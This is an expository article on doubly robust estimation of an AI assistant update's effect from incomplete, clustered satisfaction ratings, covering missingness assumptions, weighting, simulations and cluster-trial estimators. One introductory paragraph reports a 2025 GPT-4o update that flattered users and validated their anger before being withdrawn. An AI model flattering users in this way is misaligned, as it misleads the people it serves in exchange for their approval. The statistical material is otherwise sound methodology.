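# Doubly robust estimation of treatment effects from incomplete user feedback when users affect one another

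## Estimating the effect of a model update from incomplete ratings

Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method for estimating an average when some outcomes are missing. The analyst fits two models: a missingness model, which gives the probability that a person responds, and an outcome model, which gives the average outcome for people with particular characteristics. If the method's assumptions hold, the estimate approaches the true average in large samples as long as either model is correct. *Accounting for interactions and complex inter-subject dependency in estimating treatment effect* (Prague, Wang and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as villages, to the same treatment. Companies that test a new version of an AI system on their users and hear back from only some of them face a similar problem.

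Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to organizations. Each customer has a workspace where colleagues share files, instructions and earlier conversations with the assistant. The company switches a random half of the workspaces to an updated model and keeps the rest on the old one. A month later, the company asks every user in the app, once, whether they are satisfied with the assistant, and most don't answer. The company wants to know whether the update helped.

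Real products have the same features. Microsoft runs what it calls tenant-randomized A/B tests, in which all users in one company, school or agency get the same version of a product. According to OpenAI's help page *Projects in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on anything in a shared project, including chats, uploaded files and custom instructions, so one colleague's input can change the answers another receives.

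Companies also act on such ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on a small number of users, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to missing ratings, and a complete set might have looked just as good, since the people who tried the model seemed to like it. User satisfaction is only one measure of whether an update is an improvement, but a company that relies on it needs to measure it correctly.

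### Potential outcomes and notation

Each user in the example has two potential outcomes: their satisfaction if their workspace gets the update, and their satisfaction if it keeps the old model. The difference between them is the effect of the update on that user. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because a workspace has only one version at a time. An experiment can try to estimate the average of these differences over many users, called the average treatment effect.

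The notation below largely follows the trial literature.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $i$, $j$ | cluster, and person within it | workspace, and user within it |
| $X_{ij}$ | baseline covariates, measured before treatment | job role, past usage |
| $X_i$ | baseline covariates of everyone in cluster $i$ | roles and past usage of all colleagues |
| $A_i$ | treatment arm | 1 for the update, 0 for the old model |
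| $Y_{ij}$ | outcome | 1 if the user is satisfied, 0 if not |
| $R_{ij}$ | response indicator | 1 if the user answers, 0 if not |
| $Y_{ij}(1)$, $Y_{ij}(0)$ | potential outcomes | satisfaction with the workspace on the update, and on the old model |

A user who never answers is still either satisfied or not, so $Y_{ij}$ has a value for them, but the company does not know it.

Randomization makes $A_i$ independent of the covariates and of the potential outcomes. Before the switch, the two sets of workspaces are therefore alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If every user answered, the company could estimate the effect without a model by subtracting the average answer in one arm from the average in the other. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, make this point about optional satisfaction surveys at technology companies, where the answers are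 rarely complete.

### Why randomizing the update does not randomize who rates it

The company assigns $A_i$ at random, but each user determines $R_{ij}$ after a month with the model they received. An update can therefore change who answers as well as how satisfied people are.

For example, suppose each arm has 1,000 users, half of whom use the assistant daily and half only occasionally. Whichever model they have, 80% of the daily users and 40% of the occasional users are satisfied, so true satisfaction is 60% in both arms and the update has no effect. With the old model, 10% of each group answer the app's question, which gives 100 answers, 60 of them favorable. The updated model encourages longer sessions, and the app asks its question at the end of long sessions, so 30% of the daily users now answer, while the occasional users still answer at 10%. The company receives 150 answers from daily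 users and 50 from occasional users, and 140 of the 200 are favorable. Reported satisfaction rises from 60% to 70%, although true satisfaction is still 60%.

Yildiz and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation. User sentiment was identical in both arms, but the treatment raised the response rate from about 9% to about 15%. Background variables influenced both sentiment and the decision to respond. A plain comparison of respondents showed a difference of 7 percentage points, although the true effect was zero. A larger experiment would not have removed this error, because it comes from who responds and not from chance.

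### Three classes of missing ratings

How much a company can repair depends on why the ratings are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Ratings are **missing completely at random** if the chance that a rating is recorded does not depend on the covariates, the arm or the outcome, as when a server fault deletes a random tenth of all ratings. The recorded ratings are then a smaller but representative sample.

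**Missing at random.** Whether a rating is recorded does not depend on the outcome itself, once the analyst takes the recorded covariates and the arm into account. The invented example above belongs here. Daily users answer more often and are more satisfied, but among daily users in the same arm, the satisfied and the dissatisfied answer at the same rate. For clustered data, Prague and colleagues use a version that they call restricted missing at random:

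$$P(R_{ij}=1 \mid X_i, A_i, Y_i) = P(R_{ij}=1 \mid X_i, A_i),$$

where $Y_i$ collects the outcomes of everyone in the cluster. The condition therefore covers colleagues' satisfaction as well as the user's own. If a delighted colleague talks someone into answering the survey, and nothing in the recorded covariates accounts for that delight, the condition fails.

Ratings are **missing not at random** when whether a rating is recorded depends on the outcome even after the analyst has accounted for the covariates and the arm. For example, a user might leave a rating because the assistant has just ruined an afternoon's work. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat feedback on language models as missing not at random, on the grounds that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave it. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*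 (2025) instead describes both satisfied and dissatisfied users clicking feedback buttons in software more often than neutral ones. The average rating is too low if mainly unhappy users respond, but the errors may partly cancel if both extremes do.

Analysts often assume that the milder case holds instead of the last one. For example, Morandi and Viswanathan consider the assumption that, within a single conversation topic, whether an interaction gets feedback is unrelated to whether it was good. They call this a strong assumption, and their preferred model relaxes it.

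The term "missing at random" has caused confusion. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, trace it to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin and show that later authors used it for two different conditions. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred in a dataset, while the stronger condition concerns every pattern that could have occurred. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, point out that the stronger condition is the one that justifies claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples. The equation above states the stronger kind of condition.

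Mathur and colleagues also argue that investigators should defend the assumption by describing what causes people to respond, since few people can judge an abstract statement about independence. For the workspace experiment, this means asking when the app shows its question, who sees it and what makes someone answer. Mathur and colleagues prove that adjusting for an extra variable can create a new problem, so adjusting for every variable in the database can't replace this work. For example, a recorded variable may have two hidden causes, one that also affects satisfaction and another that also affects responding. Adjusting for that variable links satisfaction to responding, even if the two were unrelated before.

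### Identification and consistency

Identification is the question of whether even unlimited data could determine the effect of the update. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a causal quantity as identified when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Identification is a problem even with complete ratings, because we observe only one of each user's two potential outcomes. Randomization solves this problem, but it doesn't solve the additional one created by missing ratings.

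If ratings are missing at random, and users of every kind have some chance of responding, the average outcome in arm $a$ is identified:

$$E[Y_{ij}(a)] = E\big\{E[Y_{ij} \mid X_i, A_i=a, R_{ij}=1]\big\}.$$

The analyst averages the ratings from respondents of each kind, then weights each average by that kind's share of all users. In the invented example, satisfaction is 80% among daily users who respond and 40% among occasional users who respond. Each kind makes up half of all users, so the corrected figure is 60% in both arms, and the false gain of 10 points disappears.

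Without an assumption about the users who don't answer, we can conclude very little from the data. If 10 out of 100 users of the same kind in the same arm answer, and 8 of those are satisfied, then satisfaction among all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if every silent user is dissatisfied, to 98%, if every silent user is satisfied. The range would be the same for a million users with the same proportions. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a set of values but not to a single one. The recorded answers also cannot show which class of missingness applies, because determining that would require knowing how satisfied the silent users were.

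Consistency is a property of an estimator, that is, of the procedure that turns data into a number. An estimator is consistent if its result gets arbitrarily close to the target as the sample grows, which in a cluster-randomized experiment means as the number of clusters grows. It is always worth asking what the target is. The average among respondents is a perfectly consistent estimator of $E[Y \mid R=1]$, the satisfaction of people who respond, and usually a poor one of $E[Y]$, the satisfaction of everyone. (Jung and colleagues use "consistency" in its other common sense, for the condition that a person's observed outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment they received.)

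### How users can affect one another

So far we have assumed that users don't affect one another. In a workspace, users are colleagues who influence one another, and statisticians call this influence interference.

Covariate interference occurs when one person's outcome or response depends on other people's baseline characteristics. For example, a new employee may be happier with the assistant because a colleague who was already an expert before the experiment has filled the workspace with good instructions. Two new employees with identical individual covariates can therefore differ in expected satisfaction because their colleagues differ.

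Treatment interference occurs when one person's outcome depends on the treatment given to other people. For example, a consultancy using the updated model might send its reports to a client using the old one. If the client's staff upload the reports to their workspace and their assistant gives better answers because of them, the update has improved satisfaction in the control group.

Assigning whole workspaces deals with some of this. Everyone in a workspace has the same model, so the measured effect includes whatever colleagues pass to each other because of the update. The comparison works only if workspaces don't affect each other. This assumption is called partial interference (interference within groups but not between them), and the consultancy and its client violate it.

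### The effect the company wants to know

The company is deciding whether to give the update to everybody. The relevant quantity is the average satisfaction of all users if every workspace had the update, minus the average satisfaction of the same users if none did:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big[Y_{ij}(\mathbf{1}) - Y_{ij}(\mathbf{0})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a full rollout and $\mathbf{0}$ for no rollout. If workspaces do not affect each other, $Y_{ij}(\mathbf{1})$ equals the simpler $Y_{ij}(1)$, and the experiment can substitute for the rollout. The review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect" as names for this contrast.

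Switching one person at a time can have a quite different effect from switching everyone. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this distinction for trials that pay or encourage individuals to quit social media. A teenager who quits alone still has friends who use it heavily, so her result may be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole school quit. Likewise, if only one analyst gets the updated assistant, she still works with documents that her colleagues wrote with the old one.

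The effect $\tau$ is an average that gives every user equal weight. *Handling incomplete outcomes and covariates in cluster-randomized trials* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2024) estimates an average that gives every cluster equal weight, and the two averages can differ when the effect varies with cluster size. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 10 points in nine workspaces of 10 users each and has no effect in a tenth workspace of 1,000 users. The average effect is 9 points over workspaces and about 0.8 points over users.

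Finally, the difference between the average ratings of respondents in each arm is not $\tau$, because it mixes the effect of the update with the change in who responds. Yildiz and colleagues also define the effect on users who received the treatment and responded to the survey. This is a causal effect, since it compares the same people under both versions, but it leaves out the users who did not respond, who are most of the people a rollout would reach.

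The estimator of Prague and colleagues targets an average over everyone, whether or not they respond. Their result allows for covariate interference but requires that outcomes be missing at random given the recorded covariates and treatment, and that clusters be independent. Can it measure $\tau$ for an AI assistant whose users may decide whether to rate it based on how satisfied they are, and may pass the effects of an update on to people who never received it?

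## How the augmented weighting estimator works

The company first has to estimate average satisfaction in each arm. To do this, the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator combines two simpler methods: predicting the answers of users who did not respond, and giving more weight to respondents from groups that rarely answer. The method is easiest to follow for a single arm whose users do not affect one another. The version for clusters has the same structure.

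Suppose 10,000 users have the updated model: 8,000 casual users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 2,000 experts, 50% of whom are satisfied. Average satisfaction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, or 74%. Casual users answer the app's question with probability 0.02 and experts with probability 0.10, whether or not they are satisfied. The company can expect 160 answers from casual users, 128 of them favorable, and 200 from experts, 100 of them favorable. In total, 228 of the 360 answers are favorable, or 63.3%. The raters' average is too low because experts, who are less satisfied, are a fifth of the users but more than half of the raters.

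Let $\pi(X)$ be the true probability that a user with covariates $X$ responds, and $m(X)$ the true average outcome among such users. Here $X$ is just the user's type. The analyst knows neither function and has to fit both. The fitted versions are $\hat\pi(X)$, from the missingness model, and $\hat m(X)$, from the outcome model.

### Predicting every user's answer

One method uses only the outcome model. The analyst fits it to the respondents, predicts an answer for every user, and averages the predictions:

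$$\hat\mu_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum \hat m(X).$$

In the example, 80% of the casual raters and 50% of the expert raters are satisfied. The analyst predicts 0.8 for all 8,000 casual users and 0.5 for all 2,000 experts, and the average is 0.74. This works because the ratings are missing at random.

If the analyst ignores user type and predicts 0.6 for everyone, the estimate is 0.6, and nothing in the method corrects it. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, points out that an outcome model has data only from respondents, so its predictions for the kinds of people who seldom respond are extrapolations. The usual checks of model fit can't detect errors in those predictions, because there are hardly any answers to compare them with.

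### Weighting the answers that arrive

The other method uses only the missingness model. The analyst divides each recorded answer by the respondent's probability of responding:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{weight}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{R\,Y}{\hat\pi(X)}.$$

Each casual user who answers represents 1/0.02 = 50 casual users, and each expert who answers represents 1/0.10 = 10 experts. The 128 favorable answers from casual users therefore count as 6,400, and the 100 from experts count as 1,000. The total is 7,400 out of 10,000, which is again 0.74.

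This method fails if the response probabilities are wrong. An analyst who assigns everyone the overall response rate of 0.036 gets an estimate of 0.633, the same as the raters' plain average. However, the missingness model is easier to check than the outcome model, because the company knows for all 10,000 users whether they answered.

### Adding a correction to the predictions

The AIPW estimator starts with the predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

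$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\{\hat m(X)+\frac{R\,\big(Y-\hat m(X)\big)}{\hat\pi(X)}\right\}.$$

Silent users have $R=0$, so they contribute only their prediction. Respondents also contribute their prediction error, $Y-\hat m(X)$, multiplied by the number of users each represents. If the predictions are too low on average, the weighted errors average out positive and raise the estimate.

One analyst predicts 0.6 for everyone but has the correct response probabilities. Among the casual raters, 128 are satisfied, with an error of +0.4 each, and 32 are not, with an error of −0.6 each. These errors add up to 32, and weighting them by 50 gives 1,600. Among the experts, 100 errors of +0.4 and 100 errors of −0.6 add up to −20, and weighting by 10 gives −200. The total is 1,400, or 0.14 per user, so the estimate is 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74.

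| Predictions | Response probabilities | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 for everyone | correct | 0.60 | +0.14 | 0.74 |
| correct | 0.036 for everyone | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.036 for everyone | 0.60 | +0.033 | 0.633 |

When the predictions are correct, the errors within each type cancel, so the weight the analyst gives them doesn't matter. The estimate is no better than the raters' average when both models are wrong.

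Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) introduced the general form of this estimator in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, for regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for some people. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) found the same correction in work on sample surveys by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976). Survey designers choose whom to sample, so they know each person's probability of being sampled, whereas a company waiting for ratings has to estimate each user's probability of giving one.

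The estimator was later called "doubly robust" because it is consistent if either model is correct. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, credit a 1999 paper by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing this property. They extended the approach to studies that follow people over time, and recommended it for routine use because it gives the analyst two chances to get a nearly correct answer.

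### Why one correct model is enough

The table shows the property for one set of numbers, and a short calculation shows it in general. Treat the fitted functions as fixed and consider users with the same covariates $X$. A share $\pi(X)$ of them respond. Because ratings are missing at random, those who respond have the average outcome $m(X)$, so their average prediction error is $m(X)-\hat m(X)$. The average contribution of these users to the estimate is therefore

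$$\hat m(X)+\frac{\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)}\big(m(X)-\hat m(X)\big).$$

It should be $m(X)$. Subtracting $m(X)$ and averaging over all users gives the bias:

$$\text{bias}=E\left[\left(\frac{\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)}-1\right)\big(m(X)-\hat m(X)\big)\right].$$

The first factor is zero for every user if the missingness model is correct, and the second is zero for every user if the outcome model is correct, so the product is zero if either model is correct. In the last row of the table, neither factor is zero. For casual users the product is (0.02/0.036 − 1) × (0.8 − 0.6) = −0.089, and for experts it is (0.10/0.036 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.178. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a bias of −0.107, which equals 0.633 − 0.74.

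The formula also covers cases between these extremes. If the response probabilities are correct for casual users and the predictions are correct for experts, the estimate has no bias, even though both models are wrong for some users. When both errors are small, the bias is smaller still because the errors are multiplied. For example, if $\pi/\hat\pi$ is 1.1 and the predictions are 5 points too low, the bias is half a point.

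Overstating a response probability can at worst leave the outcome model's error uncorrected, because fitted probabilities cannot exceed 1 and so the first factor is never below −1. Understating it can multiply that error without limit. Tan gives the example of a true probability of 0.01 and a fitted probability of 0.001. The difference is only 0.009, but the weight is ten times too large and the first factor is 9. If the predictions for these users are 5 points too low, the corrected figure is 45 points too high.

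The derivation relied on the missing-at-random assumption when it set respondents' average outcome equal to $m(X)$. If satisfaction affects who responds, that step fails, and using the correct response probabilities given $X$ no longer removes the bias.

Bang and Robins suggest checking the two models by comparing the AIPW estimate with the estimates from prediction alone and from weighting alone. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, a model is suspect. They acknowledge that wrong models can agree, but expect this to be uncommon. However, it can easily happen when both models omit the same covariate. If the company in the example had no record of user type, it could do no better than predict 0.633 for every user and assign every user a response probability of 0.036. Prediction, weighting and AIPW would then all give 0.633.

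### From one arm to the effect of the update

To estimate the effect of the update, the analyst estimates average satisfaction under each version and subtracts. Let $p_a$ be the probability of assignment to arm $a$, which is one half in the workspace experiment, and let $I(A=a)$ be 1 for users in arm $a$ and 0 for everyone else. Then

$$\hat\mu_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\{\hat m_a(X)+\frac{I(A=a)\,R\,\big(Y-\hat m_a(X)\big)}{p_a\,\hat\pi_a(X)}\right\},\qquad \hat\tau=\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0.$$

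Each arm has its own outcome and missingness models, and the sum now runs over the users in both arms. The analyst predicts how satisfied each user would be with the update and with the old model, then corrects each set of predictions using errors from the arm that had that version. A casual user who is assigned to an arm with probability 0.5 and answers with probability 0.02 represents 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 users, half of whom are in the other arm.

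*Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (Yang, Thomas and Li, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for observational studies, where the treatment is not randomized and the analyst has to model who receives it. Here the company chose $p_a$, so the only probabilities it has to estimate are those of responding.

The bias of $\hat\tau$ is the bias in the updated arm minus the bias in the old one. The two cancel if they are equal, but there is little reason to expect that if the update changes who responds. For example, suppose casual users and experts are each as satisfied with the new model as with the old one, but the two types respond at the same rate only when they have the old model. An analyst who ignores user type in both the response model and the outcome model would estimate 0.74 for the old model and 0.633 for the update, and would report a loss of almost 11 points even though satisfaction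 had not changed.

### Positivity and small response probabilities

Dividing by $\hat\pi(X)$ requires every kind of user to have some chance of responding, a condition called positivity. Bang and Robins state it as $\pi(X)>0$, while Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, use the stricter $\pi(X)\ge\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. If the app never shows its question on phones, people who use only the phone app have a response probability of zero. No respondent can represent them, so any estimate of their satisfaction is extrapolated from other users.

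Probabilities that are small but above zero satisfy positivity in principle, but they make the estimate imprecise. With both models correct and a large sample, the variance for one arm is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\{\operatorname{Var}\big(m(X)\big)+E\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)}{\pi(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Tan describes this as the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without assuming a particular form for either model. The response probability is in the denominator of the variance formula, so users who seldom answer contribute most to the variance. In the example, casual users account for more than nine tenths of it, and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if all 10,000 users had answered.

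Now suppose casual users answer with probability 0.001 instead of 0.02. The company can expect eight answers from its 8,000 casual users, each with a weight of 1,000. If one of those eight had given the opposite answer, the estimate would move by 10 points, with the fitted models held fixed. The standard error is about 11 points. To bring it down to 1 point, the company would need about 1.3 million users in the arm, which a large consumer product may have but a typical business product doesn't.

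*Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (2021) considers datasets in which the share of people with recorded outcomes approaches zero as the dataset grows, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ exists. It develops a doubly robust estimator and missingness models for this case.

A low response rate and uneven weights are different problems. If a company asks a random 0.1% of its users and all of them answer, every respondent has the same known weight of 1,000, and the estimate is as good as any survey with that number of answers. It is riskier when response probabilities vary widely and the company has to guess them, because a few respondents can then receive very large weights by mistake.

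### Kang and Schafer's simulation and the replies

Kang and Schafer asked how doubly robust estimators perform when both models are slightly wrong, which is probably the usual situation. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210. Half the people responded, and their average was 200, compared with 220 for the rest. Four variables determined the outcome and influenced who responded. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables and used them in ordinary linear and logistic regressions.

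An analyst would have had little reason to reject either of the resulting models. In a sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation among respondents, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people and computed each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. When either model was correct, AIPW performed as the theory predicts, with an error below 2. When both were wrong, the error was 1.7 for prediction alone, 12.1 for weighting alone and 157 for AIPW, and AIPW did worse with 1,000 people than with 200. They also tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none did better than prediction alone. The version that Bang and Robins had recommended, which adds the inverse of the fitted response probability to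 the outcome model as a covariate, had an error of about 230,000.

Extreme weights caused most of this. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found one sample where the AIPW estimate was −2,213, although the true average was 210. The cause was a single person whose correct weight was 38.7 and whose fitted weight was 17,068.

Robins and colleagues argued that the simulation happened to favor prediction, either through "unusual luck" or through selective choice of the example. They tested this by swapping the two groups, so that the analyst saw the outcomes of the people who had previously been silent and had to estimate the same average. The table gives the root mean squared errors with both models wrong and 1,000 people per sample. The last row is a variant of AIPW in which the analyst uses the inverse-probability weights when fitting the outcome model.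 The weighted errors then add up to zero, so the estimate is the average prediction.

| Method | Original simulation | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting alone | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| AIPW | 84 | 3.4 |
| AIPW, outcome model fitted with weights | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Plain prediction went from best to worst. The AIPW figure for the original simulation differs from Kang and Schafer's 157 because a few extreme samples largely determine it. With both models wrong, the variant in the last row was less accurate than plain prediction in the original simulation but avoided the extreme errors of ordinary AIPW.

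In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) rejected the suggestion that they had picked a convenient example. They had modeled it on a study of dieting among adolescents and had expected doubly robust methods to do well. They explained that prediction had succeeded because its errors for people who did not respond, though substantial, nearly canceled out. In the reversed simulation, they showed that plotting prediction errors against fitted response probabilities reveals the problem. Adding a flexible function of those probabilities to the outcome model reduced the error to 2.8, lower than that of any method in the table.

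The remaining disagreement is about how much an analyst can learn from such checks. Kang and Schafer thought a careful analyst would see and fix the faults in an outcome model. Robins and colleagues had already argued, in effect, that when weights vary widely, the data usually contain too little information to tell which method to trust. They recommended fitting several missingness models and several outcome models and computing an estimate for each pair. If one missingness model is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree in large samples, whichever outcome model they use. For a company with eight answers from casual users, I expect the view of Robins and colleagues to be closer to the truth, because eight answers can't reveal much about a model's errors.

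The size of the weights also explains why Bang and Robins had reached a more favorable conclusion two years earlier. They simulated a missing-data problem in which the true average was 1. With both models wrong, the doubly robust estimate was too low by 0.32, compared with 0.31 for weighting alone and 0.36 for prediction alone, so combining two wrong models did no particular harm. Kang and Schafer point out that the fitted response probabilities in that simulation lay between about 0.25 and 0.5, so nobody had a weight much above 4.

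Several remedies limit the influence of extreme weights. Tsiatis and Davidian propose a hybrid that uses the AIPW formula for most people but only predictions for those whose fitted response probability falls below a threshold. Robins and colleagues favor estimators that always stay within the range of possible outcomes, as an average of predictions between 0 and 1 does. Ordinary AIPW can produce an estimate outside that range, such as 130% of users being satisfied.

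Yang and colleagues revisited the problem in 2026 by simulating observational studies of 500 people with a true treatment effect of 1. In their hardest case, only a tenth of the people were treated, and they differed greatly from the rest. Even with both models correct, the doubly robust estimator had a root mean squared error of 2.31, compared with 0.51 for prediction alone. Its error was 0.89 when only the treatment model was wrong and 4.06 when only the outcome model was wrong. A good outcome model therefore matters much more than a good treatment model when weights are extreme.

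Yang and colleagues recommend trimming, which leaves out people with extreme fitted probabilities. Trimming those below 5% or above 95% cut the error from 2.31 to 0.25. However, everyone in their simulation had the same treatment effect, so trimming did not change the correct answer. In the satisfaction example, a 5% threshold would remove all 8,000 casual users and leave an estimate of 0.5 for the experts, which may be precise but does not tell the company about all of its users, as it wanted.

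### Machine-learned models and cross-fitting

Analysts can reduce the risk that both models are wrong by using more flexible ones. A company may have hundreds of covariates for each user, and machine-learning methods can find patterns in them that a simple regression would miss. Flexible models usually approach the truth slowly as data accumulate, but the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which chance error shrinks. With 10,000 observations, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so two fairly rough models can be good enough.

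Flexible models also overfit, meaning that they reproduce chance patterns in the data along with real ones. If an outcome model reproduces every respondent's answer exactly, all the errors $Y-\hat m(X)$ are zero, and so is the correction, whatever the weights. The estimate then depends entirely on the predictions for silent users, which may be poor.

Cross-fitting prevents this by never using a person's own answer to predict that answer. The analyst divides the users into, say, five groups, fits both models on four of them, and uses the fitted models to calculate the AIPW contributions of the users in the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the contributions of all users. In the workspace experiment, each group should consist of whole workspaces, because colleagues' answers may resemble one another.

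*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combines cross-fitting with formulas that, like AIPW, are insensitive to small errors in the fitted models. Both parts seem to matter, since in the simulations of *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), such formulas often gave unreliable inferences without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting helped little with formulas that lacked this insensitivity. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) reports that doubly robust estimators with machine learning and cross-fitting outperformed both machine learning without cross-fitting and simple models of the wrong form, but took much longer to compute.

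Cross-fitting does not make up for a shortage of answers. The missingness model can be fitted to all 10,000 users, but the outcome model can be fitted only to those who gave ratings. If eight casual users answer and the analyst divides the data into five groups, each outcome model has only six or seven of their answers to predict the satisfaction of 8,000 people from.

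## The cluster-trial result on missing outcomes and shared covariates

Prague and colleagues adapted the AIPW formula to clusters, whose members' answers may resemble one another. They also worked out when the analyst can leave other people's covariates out of the models.

### The estimating equation

Let average satisfaction in arm $a$ be $\mu(a)=\beta_0+\beta_A a$. Then $\beta_0$ is average satisfaction with the old model, and $\beta_A$ is the effect of the update. The estimates are the values of these two numbers that solve

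$$0=\sum_i\Big[D_i(A_i)^\top V_i^{-1}W_i\big(Y_i-\hat m_i(A_i)\big)+\sum_{a=0,1}p_a\,D_i(a)^\top V_i^{-1}\big(\hat m_i(a)-\mu_i(a)\big)\Big].$$

Like the AIPW formula, the equation combines weighted errors with predictions. Its terms have the following meanings:

- $Y_i-\hat m_i(A_i)$ lists the prediction errors for the users in workspace $i$, using the outcome model for the version that the workspace has.
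- $W_i$ multiplies each respondent's error by $1/\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is their fitted response probability, and each silent user's error by zero.
- $\hat m_i(a)-\mu_i(a)$ is the difference between each user's predicted satisfaction with version $a$ and the average for that version. It appears for both versions, and $p_a$ is again the probability of assignment to arm $a$.
- $D_i(a)$ contains the row $(1, a)$ for each user, which produces two equations for the two unknowns.
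- $V_i$ is the working covariance matrix, the analyst's guess at how much satisfaction varies and how closely colleagues' answers resemble one another.

The simplest guess is independence, meaning that colleagues' answers are uncorrelated. If the analyst also treats all answers as equally variable, the solution equals the estimate $\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0$ from the single-user formula. Another common choice is an exchangeable structure, meaning that every pair of colleagues has the same correlation. A wrong guess reduces precision but does not make the estimator inconsistent, provided the weights are in the right place.

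Prague et al. multiply the errors by $W_i$ before $V_i^{-1}$ combines them across colleagues. If a user answers with probability 0.02, their error has a weight of 50 when they answer and zero otherwise, so on average it counts once, whatever their colleagues do. Much standard software uses $W_i^{1/2}V_i^{-1}W_i^{1/2}$ instead. The two versions agree when $V_i$ treats colleagues' errors as independent. Otherwise, the symmetric version also multiplies a user's error by the square root of a colleague's weight, which is zero if the colleague doesn't answer. If two colleagues each answer with probability 0.02, independently of each other, the factor for that pair averages 0.02 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.02. If they each answer with probability 0.5, it averages 0.5. The symmetric version therefore counts people who seldom answer too little, which is the problem that weighting should solve. A correct outcome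 model would still protect the estimate, because its errors average zero under either set of weights.

The mistake can be large. *CRTgeeDR* (Prague, Wang and De Gruttola, 2017) describes an R package for the method and compares it with geepack, a widely used alternative. Its simulations had 100 clusters of about 100 people, with a quarter of the outcomes missing and a true effect of 0.94 on the log-odds scale. Weighting in geepack with an exchangeable correlation structure overstated the effect by 0.58 on average, and only 19% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The same analysis in CRTgeeDR had an average error of 0.003, and 94% of its intervals contained the true value.

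Each arm still has its own outcome model, so the analyst does not have to specify in advance whether the update helps experts more than beginners. Prague and colleagues fit a single missingness model to both arms, with the arm as a covariate, because separate regressions can make the weights less stable. But if the update changes which users answer, a single model is correct only if it includes interactions between the arm and the other covariates.

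### What the estimator assumes

The consistency result needs all of the following:

- The company assigns workspaces to the arms at random, with a known probability.
- Workspaces are independent of one another, and there are many of them.
- The company has a full set of covariates for every user, silent users included, and measured all of them before the switch.
- Outcomes satisfy restricted missingness at random: given the arm and everyone's baseline covariates, whether a user answers does not depend on the satisfaction of anyone in the workspace.
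- Every user's response probability stays above some fixed positive number.
- Workspace size is unrelated to the outcomes.
- Either the missingness model or the outcome model is correct.

The assumption is "restricted" because, unlike ordinary missingness at random, it does not allow whether a user responds to depend even on outcomes that the company recorded. In a study that follows people until they drop out, an analyst can model that dependence one step at a time, because each person's earlier outcomes are known. The users in a workspace have no such order. Any subset of them may fail to respond, so 20 users have more than a million possible patterns of response. Prague and colleagues therefore rule out any dependence on outcomes. The restricted assumption would fail, for example, if the app showed each user the average of their colleagues' ratings next to its question and a poor average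 made people more likely to answer, even though the company had recorded those ratings.

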